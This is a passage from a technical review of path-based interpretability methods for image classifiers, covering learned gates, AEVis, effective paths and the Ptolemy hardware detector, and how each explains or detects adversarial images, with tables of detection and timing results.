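| Guided Backpropagation | 0.702 | 0.243 | 0.044 |
| Pixel times gradient | 0.723 | 0.242 | 0.043 |
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient (NeuronMCT) | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.010 |
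| Pathway gradient (NeuronIntGrad) | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Measuring contributions at hidden neurons worked much better than applying the same measures directly to pixels. Khakzar and colleagues suggest this is because a single pixel of an object matters little when its neighbours remain, while a hidden neuron responds to a whole group of related pixels. The pathway gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM, gave much finer detail, and passed the randomisation test on ResNet-50.

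Khakzar and colleagues take these results as confirmation that contribution-based paths carry the critical input features. The maps mark pixels that matter, so the paths can't be arbitrary. But the experiments don't compare ways of choosing a path. They left out maps from elimination-based paths because they considered them senseless to make, and they didn't try random sets of active neurons.

### Can a detector still use the gates?

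A detector only needs a vector that differs between clean and manipulated images, whether or not that vector represents a path that produced the original output. The dead neurons therefore don't invalidate Wang and colleagues' AUROC figures, but they do affect what one can conclude from the similarity of two paths.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, compared gate vectors in networks with a backdoor. They described critical data routing paths as those that contribute most to the prediction. Flipping or otherwise transforming a triggered image often disables the backdoor because the trigger is no longer in the expected place. The transformed image's path correlated strongly with the clean image's path, but the untransformed triggered image's path did not. Li and colleagues said that these correlations explain why only the untransformed triggered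 images receive the attacker's class.

Images may have similar gates because they share a predicted class, rather than the reverse. The gates are fitted to reproduce the network's output, so two images with the same predicted class will tend to have similar gates, however the network reached that class. This may also be why the tabby cat's upper-layer gates resembled those of a car wheel.

Wang and colleagues' detection test is less open to this objection. They assigned the target classes by shuffling the original ones, so each class was the intended answer for equal numbers of adversarial and clean images, and the predicted class alone could hardly separate the two groups. The classifier must have used something else in the gates, perhaps an unusual route through the network or perhaps just the prediction's confidence, since the gates are fitted to the full set of probabilities. Wang and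 colleagues didn't compare their detector with one given only those probabilities.

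## A panda classified as a monkey: where clean and adversarial paths separate

A detector trained on gate vectors can flag an adversarial image, but it doesn't show which features the network missed or wrongly found. AEVis, a visual analysis tool, was an early attempt to show this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) presented the first version in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, and Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended it in a paper with the same title. Both groups worked with the team that had won two 2017 competitions for attacking image classifiers, and members of that team tried the tool on their own adversarial images.

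An adversarial panda image has almost the same pixels as the clean one but is classified as a monkey. Its path must therefore diverge from the clean panda's and approach a real monkey's somewhere in the network. AEVis is designed to show where this happens and which features are involved.

### Choosing the critical neurons

The developers of AEVis call their paths datapaths. They don't use relevance propagation to find them. Instead, they look for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the prediction:

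$$N^{opt} = \arg\min_{N_s \subseteq N} \; (p(x) - p(x; N_s))^2 + \lambda |N_s|$$

Here $N$ is the set of all neurons, $p(x)$ is the network's prediction for image $x$, and $p(x; N_s)$ is its prediction when only the subset $N_s$ operates. The first term grows as the prediction changes. The second charges a price $\lambda$ for each of the $|N_s|$ neurons kept. If dropping 20 neurons lowers a probability from 1.0 to 0.9, the first term rises by 0.01, so dropping them pays if $\lambda$ is above 0.0005. (The 2018 version squared the number of neurons. The 2020 version dropped the square, which made small sets easier to find.)

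The competition winners had treated the most active neurons as the critical ones. This goes wrong when an image contains a second recognisable object. For a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, the most active neuron in ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, detected balls, and the second most active detected dogs' heads. The ball stands out in the image, but it isn't important for recognising a sheepdog.

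None of the top five feature maps chosen by the selection method responded to the ball. Four responded to features such as the dog's ears and head. The fifth responded to white stripes with black edges, which the researchers couldn't explain until they looked at more photographs and noticed the white stripe between a sheepdog's dark eyes.

ResNet-101 has millions of neurons, far too many to try every subset. Liu and colleagues therefore selected whole feature maps instead of single neurons. They solved the problem for one layer at a time, leaving the other layers intact, and gave each map a switch $z_j$ that could take any value from 0 to 1. They then approximated the change in the prediction by a first-order Taylor expansion:

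$$p(x) - p(x; \mathbf{z}) \approx \sum_j (1 - z_j)\, \mathbf{a}_j \cdot \frac{\partial p}{\partial \mathbf{a}_j}$$

where $\mathbf{a}_j$ holds the activations of map $j$. With this approximation, one backward pass provides all the gradients. If the products of activation and gradient have a positive sum, the solution ranks the maps in a layer by these products. The 2018 version is thus close to Khakzar and colleagues' NeuronMCT, and a silent map can't get onto the path.

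Cao and colleagues instead trained the switches of the whole network by gradient descent, much as Wang and colleagues trained their gates. Closing some maps now changes the activations of maps in higher layers, so neurons that had been silent could start to drive the prediction, as Khakzar and colleagues warned. Cao and colleagues didn't count how often this happened.

They did address another source of arbitrariness. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they found two almost equally good datapaths for the same picture of a deer. Each contained a map that detected the deer's head, but the two maps were different. If the clean image's path included one of these maps and the adversarial image's path included the other, the paths would look different even though the network had found a head in both images. The 2020 version therefore extracts the paths one after another and penalises each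 for its distance from the earlier ones:

$$\mathbf{z}^i_{opt} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{z}^i \in [0,1]^n} \; (p(x^i) - p(x^i; \mathbf{z}^i))^2 + \lambda |\mathbf{z}^i| + \gamma \sum_{j<i} \lVert \mathbf{z}^j_{opt} - \mathbf{z}^i \rVert_2$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of this penalty. The result can depend on which image comes first, and the penalty makes all the paths more alike. But it favours overlap in every layer, so it doesn't by itself explain why an adversarial path would shift from the panda's path to the monkey's.

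### From the ear to the monkey's face

ResNet-101 correctly classified 96.3% of the competition's 1,000 clean images but only 0.9% of their adversarial versions. One of the competition winners chose an adversarial image of a panda's head that the network had classified as a guenon, an African monkey.

For the 2018 analysis, he added ten more panda images and compared the 11 clean images with their adversarial versions. The similarity between activations on the two datapaths was almost 1.0 in the early layers, dropped sharply at one layer, and then kept falling to about 0 near the output. At the layer with the drop, the map whose activation differed most detected black patches that resemble a panda's ear. In the next layer, a map for panda faces responded to the clean images but not to the adversarial ones.

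The 2020 analysis added the monkey's path. AEVis selected, from ten guenon photographs, the one whose path was closest to the adversarial panda's. Cao and colleagues labelled five layers A to E, from input to output. The adversarial path began to leave the clean panda's path at layer A, was clearly separate by layer C, and merged with the monkey's at layer E.

To find the cause of a difference, the expert marked the neurons over one area of the image. AEVis then solved the selection problem again for the layers below, this time looking for the fewest maps that preserved the activation of the marked neurons. In one example, targeting only the affected area ranked the relevant map first, while targeting the whole feature map ranked two irrelevant maps above it.

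The expert began with the neurons over the ear at layer C and traced them to a map at layer A that detects boundaries between black and white. This map had picked up the outline of the ear in the clean image but not in the adversarial one. When he repeated the trace from failed detections at layers D and E, the same map was again the largest contributor at layer A.

He then looked for the source of the monkey classification. At layer E, a map that detects monkeys was active near the top of the adversarial image. He traced this activation to a map for monkey faces at layer C and from there to a map for animal eyes at layer B.

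| Layer | What the feature map detects | Clean panda | Adversarial panda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Black-and-white boundaries | Responds to the ear's outline | Misses the outline |
| B | Animal eyes | No eye in the top right corner | Finds a small "eye" there |
| C | Round black patches | Responds to the ear | Misses the ear |
| C | Monkey faces | Does not respond to the corner | Responds to the corner |

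The 2020 analysis corrected the expert's 2018 explanation of the monkey classification. In 2018, he had concluded that the network was misled by a dark strip with a lighter strip on each side, which looks like a guenon's nose and cheeks. But the clean panda has the same strip, and the monkey-face map didn't respond to it there. Because the strip alone couldn't explain the change, he went down another layer in 2020 and found the eye.

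The second explanation could be incomplete too, because nobody tested it by intervention. One could restore the boundary map at layer A to its clean activations and see whether the ear reappears at layer C and the panda's probability recovers. Without such a test, the missing outline remains a well-supported hypothesis about the cause. The expert also chose the image, marked the neurons and interpreted the feature maps by eye. Such a case study can show that certain activations differ and suggest a chain of causes worth testing, but it can't show how common that chain is.

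When an expert gave the same adversarial panda to VGG-16, the network classified it as a beagle. A map for a beagle's black nose responded to the panda's black ear, which ResNet-101 had missed. There was also no clear merging point. VGG-16 gave "beagle" a probability of only 0.46, compared with 0.75 to 1.0 for real beagles. The attack had been designed with knowledge of networks such as ResNet and Inception but not of VGG-16, so an attack that transfers to another network may work through different features there.

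In the second case, ResNet-101 classified a cannon as a racket with a probability of 0.997. The 2020 analysis traced this error to one map that did not respond to the shafts of the cannon's wheel, and to others that responded to streaks on the ground as if they were a racket's net and to the gun mount as if it were the racket's throat. As with the panda, the network lost some evidence for the true class and gained some for the wrong one.

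### How common is the pattern?

Cao and colleagues also looked for the separation and merging of paths in a larger set of images. They attacked ImageNet photographs with an iterative gradient method and compared each successful adversarial image with its clean source and with 20 real images of the class the network had wrongly chosen. At each layer $i$, they calculated

$$\text{diff}(i) = \lVert \mathbf{z}^{adv}(i) - \mathbf{z}^{src}(i) \rVert_2 - \lVert \mathbf{z}^{adv}(i) - \mathbf{z}^{tar}(i) \rVert_2$$

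This number rises as the adversarial path moves away from the source's path or towards the target's. They counted the pattern as present if the number rose at each of the last eight layers and was highest at the final one. Their top-K score takes the K target images whose paths are closest to the adversarial path and gives the average number of them that show the pattern. They compared AEVis with Wang and colleagues' learned gates:

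| Images | Method | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | Learned gates | 0.051 | 0.111 | 0.172 |
| Pandas | AEVis | 0.061 | 0.222 | 0.404 |
| 100 classes, 10 images each | Learned gates | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.123 |
| 100 classes, 10 images each | AEVis | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.209 |

AEVis finds the pattern more often, but its top-5 score of 0.209 means that at most 21% of the adversarial images showed it with any of their five closest targets. The definition is strict, since a single reversal in the last eight layers rules a case out, so many paths may shift towards the target less smoothly. Even so, the panda's path, which leaves one class and steadily joins another, isn't typical by this measure.

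The comparison also can't show that AEVis finds the neurons the network used. The penalty for distance between paths was meant to make this pattern easier to see, and the scores show that AEVis does find it more often. Cao and colleagues had no known correct paths to compare with, and they didn't count how often the pattern occurs when all three images are clean.

### Maps of adversarial images

The pixel map for the predicted class often hardly changes under attack, even if the attack changes the features on the path. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) attacked VGG-16 on ImageNet images with a single gradient step, many small steps, and the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small successful perturbation. For all the existing saliency methods they tried, the maps for the clean and adversarial predictions looked the same.

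Gu and Tresp's explanation concerned Guided Backpropagation, which is not an LRP method. They took images containing objects of several classes and made a map for each class. For any two classes, the maps had zeros in almost the same places, but their average strength differed by 0 to 80%. Rescaling a map for display hides such differences. They therefore divided each map by its sum, separately for red, green and blue, subtracted one class's map from the other's, and kept the positive values. Contrastive LRP uses a similar subtraction.

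The enhanced maps did change under attack. For a photograph of a vulture, the map still marked the head when the attack failed, but marked the wings when the attack succeeded and the network chose "kite". For a dog, the map shifted from the head to the body and background. Altering the marked pixels also restored more of the network's accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images than altering those marked by other methods. However, altering too many pixels also destroyed the real object. Gu and Tresp presented this as a test of the maps rather than a defence, and assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the method.

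They judged the similarity of clean and adversarial maps by eye. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* defines a numerical measure for LRP that compares the top $k$ percent of pixels by absolute relevance in the two maps. The same measure works for hidden layers, so it could show at what depth the traces separate.

### Blurring everything except the most relevant pixels

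Brama and Grinshpoun (2020), in *Heat and Blur*, used the lack of change in LRP maps as the basis for a defence. Maps from deep Taylor decomposition are nearly the same for every class, so their strongest pixels usually lie on the main object even when the network has predicted something else. The defence has these steps:

1. Classify the image and make an LRP map for the predicted class.
2. Keep the pixels whose relevance is more than two standard deviations above the mean, roughly the top 5%.
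3. Blur the whole image, then put the original values of those pixels back.
4. Classify the result.

Blurring removes much of the fine perturbation, while the restored pixels keep the object's outline sharp. Brama and Grinshpoun took this as evidence that the network still holds information about the true class after an attack. The maps only weakly support this, because a map that hardly depends on the class will mark the main object whether or not the network can still identify it.

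The experiments used VGG-19 and ImageNet images that it had classified correctly, and included only attacks that succeeded. Most attacks had 500 to 800 pairs of clean and adversarial images, but the boundary attack, which relies on the network's decisions rather than its gradients, had 175. The ranking score, borrowed from search engines, is 1 if the network ranks the top classes as it did for the clean image, and close to 0 if those classes are missing from the top of the list.

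Before the defence, top-1 accuracy was zero under every attack. The ranking score for the top class was close to 0 for targeted attacks but about 0.5 for untargeted ones. An untargeted attack often just promotes a class to which the network already gave a high probability. The defence restored much of the original ranking but not always the exact label, and it moderately lowered accuracy on clean images.

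Brama and Grinshpoun also tried an attack designed for this defence, which altered only the top 5% of pixels because the defence leaves those sharp. With a limit on the size of the perturbation, it succeeded in under 1% of attempts. However, using only those pixels severely restricts the attacker. The defence only blurs the other 95%, so a smooth perturbation there would partly survive. An attacker could also include the whole procedure in the optimisation or try to change which pixels the map selects. Brama and Grinshpoun note that earlier defences that modify the input worked against unaware attackers but broke easily once attackers took the modification into account.

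### Averaging relevance over noisy copies

An attacker tunes a perturbation to particular pixel values, so a little random noise may disrupt it. *SmoothLRP* (Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to LRP by adding Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.05) to 50 copies of an image, running LRP on each copy and averaging the maps. On clean images, the averaged map had less background noise, though participants in a small survey sometimes preferred the ordinary map because it showed more detail.

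The variance of the relevance across the copies was consistently higher for adversarial images than for clean ones. Raulf and colleagues attacked the first 300 images of ImageNet's validation set and fooled VGG-16 on 253 of them. A variance threshold set using 20 other images and their adversarial versions flagged 138 of the 253 (55%). In each flagged image, they turned the 1,000 pixels with the most variable relevance white and repeated this until the predicted label changed. This restored the correct label for 44 images, or 32% of those flagged and 17% of all successful attacks.

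Raulf and colleagues call the results preliminary. They don't report how many clean images the threshold would flag by mistake, and without that number the 55% is weak evidence of the detector's value. The network's predictions also varied more across the noisy copies when the image was adversarial, so detecting the attack may not require LRP. Whitening the same number of random pixels would be a useful comparison for the label restoration, since disrupting a finely tuned perturbation anywhere may sometimes be enough to restore the label.

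### Does an adversarial path really join the target's?

Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, measured a different kind of path, the route a single pixel takes as it spreads forwards through the network. Their method rotates the trained filters by 180 degrees, adds 1 to every weight, and spreads the pixel through the modified filters, blocking it wherever a ReLU or pooling layer blocked the original signal. It then records the share of the image's pixels that belongs to each feature map, which for VGG-16 gives 5,696 numbers across 18 layers. These shares do not measure relevance. Trained weights are usually much smaller than 1, so adding 1 probably makes the shares depend more on which neurons are active than on how strongly they are connected.

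Lyu and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and compared 400 groups of three images: an original, an adversarial version made with a single gradient step, and a real image of the class the network now predicted. In one example, where the network classified a deer as an airplane, the largest pathways moved gradually from the deer's towards the airplane's. But over all 18 layers, the adversarial images were farther from the real target images than the originals were, even though the network put the adversarial and target images in the same class.

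An adversarial image can therefore approach its target on a few important feature maps while becoming unusual on many others. The three sets of distances differed significantly (F = 98.7, against a threshold of 3.0), but the test treated the distances as independent, and those within a group share images. Lyu and colleagues didn't test random noise of the same size, which might also increase an image's distance from all the others.

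In tests on 297 groups of images, the pathways for rotated versions stayed closer to those for the original than to those for a real image of the other class, even when the rotation had changed the prediction. An ordinary misclassification can leave the pathways mostly intact, which fits the idea that attacks disturb them in a distinctive way. But the rotation and attack experiments used different groups of images, so the comparison is only suggestive.

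### What stays the same across attacks

In the panda example, the adversarial relevance path lost an ear and gained an eye. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found a similar division by grouping the pixels of a perturbation according to how strongly they interact. Some groups mainly lowered the score of the true class, while others mainly raised the score of the target class. The groups didn't always correspond to anything a person would recognise, so many attacks may not have such a simple explanation. More of the groups lay on the object itself when the network's training had included adversarial examples.

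The most direct evidence of a pattern across attacks comes from *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which examined how perturbations change a network's hidden layers. Each perturbation's effect was approximately a sum of several component vectors, only some of which were responsible for the attack's success. For a given target class, the components were similar across attack techniques and starting classes. Attacks that make a network classify a panda or a cannon as a monkey would thus add similar components to its hidden layers, even though the two images lose different features.

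The additions for a given target class are therefore the difference most likely to recur. The loss of evidence for the true class also recurs in the cases examined, but the features lost depend on the image and the network. The adversarial panda's path clearly merged with its target's in ResNet-101 but not in VGG-16. The type of attack mainly affects how far the prediction moves. A targeted attack can force an unrelated class, which requires a large change in the upper layers, while an untargeted attack often ends at a class similar to the true one.

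## Effective paths: flagging images that do not follow their class's usual path

A detector in use has only an image and the class that the network has given it, with no clean original for comparison. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) traced a path for each training image that the network classified correctly and merged the paths of each class. They then checked how much of a new image's path lay inside the merged path of its predicted class.

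The idea comes from software engineering. A program consists of blocks of instructions, and each run uses only some of them. Programmers use path profiling to record which sequences of blocks run often, and an abnormal path may signal a problem. Qiu and colleagues applied this to neural networks, treating neurons as the blocks and connections as the links between them. They call the path found for one image its effective path.

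### Keeping only the largest contributions

The method selects neurons by cumulative contribution and doesn't propagate relevance. It works backwards:

1. Start at the output neuron of the predicted class.
2. Multiply the activation of each input by the weight of its connection, and sort these contributions from largest to smallest.
3. Keep the fewest inputs whose contributions add up to at least a fraction θ of the neuron's value.
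4. Put these inputs and their connections on the path, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for every input kept, layer by layer, down to the image.

In the notation used for LRP, step 3 chooses for each neuron $j$ on the path the smallest set of inputs $K_j$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i \in K_j} a_i w_{ij} \ge \theta \, z_j$$

In a convolutional layer, only the inputs inside the neuron's window are candidates. Several connections on a path can share one weight in such a layer, so Qiu and colleagues count connections and weights separately.

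Suppose four inputs contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 to a neuron with a value of 10. With θ = 0.5, the inputs must supply 5, so the first is enough. With θ = 0.8, they must supply 8, so the first two are needed. The basic LRP rule would instead send 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of the neuron's relevance to the four inputs.

The cut-off discards both the small contributors and the sizes of the remaining contributions, since an input is either on the path or off it. This makes the path sensitive to small changes near the threshold. If the contributions were 4.9, 3.1, 1 and 1, the first input would fall just short of 5, so the path would include two inputs even at θ = 0.5.

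In the small network with inputs x1, x2 and x3, class A has a score of 12, of which h1 contributes 9 and h2 contributes 3. At θ = 0.5, the path keeps h1 and then x1, which supplies 2 of h1's 3 units, so this chain carries 6 of the 12 units of relevance. At θ = 0.8, h1 alone contributes less than the 9.6 units needed, so the path also keeps h2 and, in the next step, all three inputs. This method always gives connected chains, unlike selecting separately in each layer, but the losses multiply from layer to layer. In an eight-layer network such as AlexNet, θ = 0.5 guarantees only that the path carries 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, of the score. It will usually carry more, because the last input kept tends to push the total past the threshold.

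A neuron with contributions of +4 and −3 has a value of 1, and the +4 input alone is enough at any θ. The path therefore never contains evidence against a class, much like a trace made with the z-plus rule. The class also affects only the first step. Below the output, the inputs selected for each neuron depend only on the forward pass, so if the paths for "zebra" and "elephant" both include a neuron, they share everything selected beneath it.

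### How much do two classes share?

A path is a list of its parts, so merging two paths means listing every part that is on either. If one image uses connections a, b and c and another uses b, c and d, the merged path is a, b, c and d. Qiu and colleagues merged the paths of all correctly classified training images of a class to get the class path, and merged those of the whole training set to get an overall path.

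They compared class paths by the Jaccard coefficient, the number of connections in both paths divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(S_1, S_2) = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

If two paths have six connections each and share four, they have eight different connections between them. The coefficient is therefore 4/8 = 0.5, even though each path shares two thirds of its connections with the other.

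For LeNet, a small network that classifies MNIST's handwritten digits, the coefficients of the 45 pairs of digits average 0.46. Qiu and colleagues describe this as two classes sharing about half their paths, and they call the tendency of classes to use different parts of a network "path specialisation". The digit 1 has the most distinctive path, averaging about 0.35 against the other digits. The paths of 5 and 8 overlap most, at 0.60. Qiu and colleagues suggest that digits with similar shapes have similar paths.

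Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, a detector that develops the same idea, repeated the comparison on larger networks, counting neurons instead of connections and again using θ = 0.5:

| Network | Images | Average similarity of two classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v4 | ImageNet | 28.8% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 36.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 37.6% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 41.5% |
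| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 61.2% |

Gan and colleagues say the figure for CIFAR-10 is high because its ten classes resemble one another (cats and dogs, for example) more than random ImageNet classes do.

The overall path leaves out most of each network's connections. At θ = 0.5, the path merged from all the training images held 13.8% of the connections in LeNet, 17.2% in VGG-16, 20.5% in AlexNet, 22.2% in ResNet-50 and 41.7% in Inception-v4. Learned gates kept similar fractions of channels, rather than connections, for each individual image.

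When Qiu and colleagues added ImageNet's classes one by one, ResNet-50's merged path grew quickly for the first 50 classes and slowly after that. They relate this to ImageNet's roughly 100 basic categories, since a second breed of dog adds little to a path that already includes the first. The curve is weak evidence for this, because the union of any overlapping sets grows more slowly as more sets are added.

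Accuracy dropped as soon as the researchers switched off parts of the effective path, which they took as a sign that the path is representative as well as sparse. The drop shows that the network needs some of these connections, but showing that they matter more than others would require switching off an equal number of connections outside the path for comparison.

### Comparing an image with its class

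The Jaccard coefficient doesn't work for comparing one image with a class, because the class path is so much larger. Suppose an image's path has 200 connections, 190 of which are on a class path of 10,000. The coefficient would be about 0.02 even though the image follows its class almost perfectly. Qiu and colleagues therefore divide by the size of the image's path $S$ alone:

$$J_P = \frac{|S \cap S_c|}{|S|}$$

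where $S_c$ is the path of the predicted class. The example gives 0.95.

For LeNet, this number was almost exactly 1 for nearly all clean test digits, none of which had been used to build the class paths. It was below 1 for most adversarial digits. So an adversarial 3 that the network classifies as an 8 uses some connections that no training image of an 8 had used.

Larger networks needed a separate similarity for each layer. In AlexNet, every attack lowered the similarity in nearly the same pattern, with the largest drop around the boundary between the convolutional and fully connected layers. This fits with Lyu and colleagues' finding that adversarial images are farther from real images of the target class than the originals were. The adversarial panda's path may merge with the monkey's on the main features but still contain many connections that are not in the paths of real monkey images.

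Qiu and colleagues then traced a second path from the class that the network ranked second. Here adversarial images had a higher similarity than clean ones. The second-ranked class of an adversarial image is often its true class, so the image still follows much of that class's path. A clean image's second choice has no such history. Their detector combines the two signs in one score,

$$\sum_l \omega_l J_l - \sum_l \omega'_l J'_l$$

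where $J_l$ and $J'_l$ are the similarities in layer $l$ for the first and second class, and the weights $\omega_l$ and $\omega'_l$ can't be negative. A low score means that the image fits its predicted class badly and the runner-up well. The detector flags an image if its score is below a threshold.

To set the weights, Qiu and colleagues pooled examples from all the attacks and trained on 10% of them. They tested on the other 90%. The table gives the AUROCs for untargeted attacks, which may end at any wrong class:

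| Attack | LeNet, MNIST | AlexNet, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Many small steps (BIM) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| DeepFool (seeks a small total change) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values for BIM to its repeated changes to every pixel, which make the path of the second-ranked class behave a little differently. Results are generally better for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet, which they think is because ResNet-50 has more layers to compare. Making adversarial images takes a lot of computation, so the ImageNet columns come from attacks on only one test image per class.

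On AlexNet, a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack was easier to detect (AUROC 0.94) than the untargeted version. Pushing an image into one particular class takes a larger perturbation, which probably disturbs the path more. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous printed pattern that fools the network wherever it appears. The AUROC for detecting these patches rose from 0.80 when the patch was a tenth of the image's size to 0.90 when it was half.

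### What was wrong with learned gates

Qiu and colleagues presented effective paths as a replacement for critical data routing paths. Their first complaint was that learned gates need a new round of training for every image, with settings to tune. Extracting an effective path needs only the activations from one forward pass. They measured the difference in seconds per image:

| Method | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
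| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned gates | 106.4 | 406.3 |
| Effective path, whole network | 1.43 | 68.32 |
| Effective path, only the layers needed for detection | 0.43 | 0.83 |

Their second complaint was that the gate vectors are long. A detector with thousands of inputs can easily learn the peculiarities of the attacks in its training set, while the effective-path detector uses only two numbers per layer. Gates also can't be merged as simply as effective paths, because a channel's gate takes different values on different images.

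The tests support the second complaint. Qiu and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on both sets of features. Their simplest classifier, the linear score, beat a random forest trained on gates, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It did so for seven of nine kinds of manipulated input, all except patches and random images. The linear score needed only about 100 training images for its performance to stabilize, and it also worked on attacks missing from its training set. The gate-based linear detector did poorly on targeted attacks until its training included some.

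Qiu and colleagues concluded that the defence needs no knowledge of a specific attack. This is true of the class paths, which come from clean images. The layer weights come from adversarial examples, though these may be from other attacks.

Two of their checks cast doubt on whether detection depends on finding a critical path from the pixels to the output. First, they varied θ on AlexNet under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The AUROC was 0.77 at θ = 0.1, 0.84 at 0.3, 0.86 at 0.5, 0.87 at both 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.86 at 1.0. The path at θ = 1.0 is about ten times the size of the one at 0.3, so detection doesn't require a sparse path. Second, they traced AlexNet's path from the output only part of the way back to the pixels. Tracing past the three fully connected layers did not improve detection further, except for random images, which also needed one convolutional layer.

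The detector therefore gets most of its information from AlexNet's top layers, so a partial path is sufficient. But those layers also show how close the decision between two classes was. An untargeted attack often leaves the true class in second place, and the score was designed to use this. A useful control would be a detector that uses only the network's class scores.

### Ptolemy: extracting paths while the network runs

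A detector must be fast to reject an adversarial image before anything acts on it. According to Gan and colleagues, an ordinary software version of backward extraction multiplied the running time by 15.4 on AlexNet and 50.7 on ResNet-50. Fewer than 5% of neurons are usually on the path, even at θ = 0.9, so extraction adds little arithmetic. It is slow because the system must store every product of activation and weight until the network predicts a class, and because sorting is hard to do in parallel.

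Ptolemy stores a path as a string of bits, one per neuron, with 1 for each neuron on the path and 0 for the rest. To make a class path, it combines the strings of the correctly classified training images with a bitwise "or", which writes a 1 wherever any image has one. To compare an image with a class, it combines their strings with a bitwise "and" and divides the number of 1s in the result by the number in the image's string. If the image has 11010010 and the class has 11011000, the "and" gives 11010000, and the similarity is 3/4. A random forest of 100 decision trees then classifies the image as adversarial or clean. On AlexNet, this step takes about 2,000 operations, a negligible part of the computation.

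Gan and colleagues offer three ways to reduce the overhead of extraction. The first is to trace only some layers, as in the 2019 work. The second is to replace the cumulative cut-off with a fixed threshold, so that each contribution needs only a comparison and one stored bit, with no sorting. The third is to extract the path forwards, picking each layer's most active neurons as soon as that layer has finished. Extraction for one layer then runs while the network computes the next, which removes most of the delay.

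A backward path starts from the predicted class and contains the neurons that supported it, while a forward path contains whichever neurons were strongly active. For example, ResNet-101's most active neuron for the photograph of a Shetland sheepdog detected balls, so it would be on a forward path for that photograph even though it contributed little to "sheepdog". Forward paths are therefore not class-discriminative, and the detector uses the class only to select which class path to compare them with.

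These are the time and energy requirements of the four versions that Gan and colleagues tested, as multiples of those for classification alone. The mixed version uses the fixed threshold in the lower half of the network and the cumulative cut-off in the upper half.

| Version | Time, AlexNet | Energy, AlexNet | Time, ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backward, cumulative cut-off | 12.3 | 7.7 | 195.4 |
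| Backward, mixed | 1.7 | 1.4 | 47.3 |
| Backward, fixed threshold | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Forward, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 1.16 | 2.1 |

The 2% figure for extra time applies to forward extraction on AlexNet. On ResNet-18, which has more layers and a larger share of important neurons, forward extraction doubles the time. Backward extraction with the cumulative cut-off also becomes practical on AlexNet if it stops after three layers. It then takes 1.1 times the time and energy, with almost no loss of accuracy.

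All these figures assume special hardware. Gan and colleagues designed additions to an ordinary neural-network accelerator, mainly a unit that sorts contributions and assembles the bit string. A small processor runs the random forest. Their compiler overlaps classification with extraction, and saves memory by recomputing the few products the path needs instead of storing every product. The additions increase the chip's area by 5.2%. The timings come from a simulator based on the circuit design, not from a manufactured chip.

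With the cumulative cut-off at θ = 0.5, Ptolemy reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on AlexNet. The average was 0.86 at θ = 0.1 and 0.91 at θ = 0.9, where class paths are larger and harder to tell apart because they overlap more. The backward versions beat the 2019 detector by up to 0.02 and learned gates by up to 0.1. The forward version was 0.03 below the 2019 detector because it ignores the class. On ResNet-50, the cumulative version and the 2019 detector were practically equal, at 0.900 and 0.898. Ptolemy's main advance is therefore in speed.

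The comparison also shows how much an AUROC depends on the set-up. Against Carlini–Wagner attacks on ImageNet, Gan and colleagues report 0.95 for Ptolemy and 0.94 for the earlier method. In 2019, the earlier method's linear score had reached only 0.86 on AlexNet. A stronger final classifier may explain part of the rise from 0.86 to 0.94, since random forests had also done best in the 2019 tests.

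Gan and colleagues also tested Ptolemy against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. It caught fewer of these attacks than ordinary ones, and fewer still as the attackers imitated more of AlexNet's layers, but the researchers reported that it remained effective. Detection accuracy did not depend strongly on how similar the paths of the two classes involved in an attack were. These results are encouraging, but the test may understate the danger because the attackers tried to copy a clean image's activations, which is harder than copying only its path. Gan and colleagues left attacks aimed directly at the path to future work.

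Later hardware-supported detectors instead measured how the output responds to random disturbances. In *HASI*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) injected noise into the network and reported detecting 87% of adversarial inputs on average, at 1.58 to 2 times the normal running time. Their later system, *DNNShield* (2022), randomly drops parts of the network and detected 86% of adversarial inputs on VGG-16 and 88% on ResNet-50. These are detection rates at a chosen threshold, so they can't be compared directly with Ptolemy's AUROCs.

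### When an honest image takes an unusual path

A class path records which connections the training images of that class used. Leaving the path is suspicious if those images cover almost every way an unaltered image of the class can look, but otherwise it may only mean that the image is unlike the training images. For example, if all the training photographs of a fish show it from the side or in an angler's hands, a photograph taken from above may use connections that no training image used. The detector could then flag it even if the network classifies it correctly.

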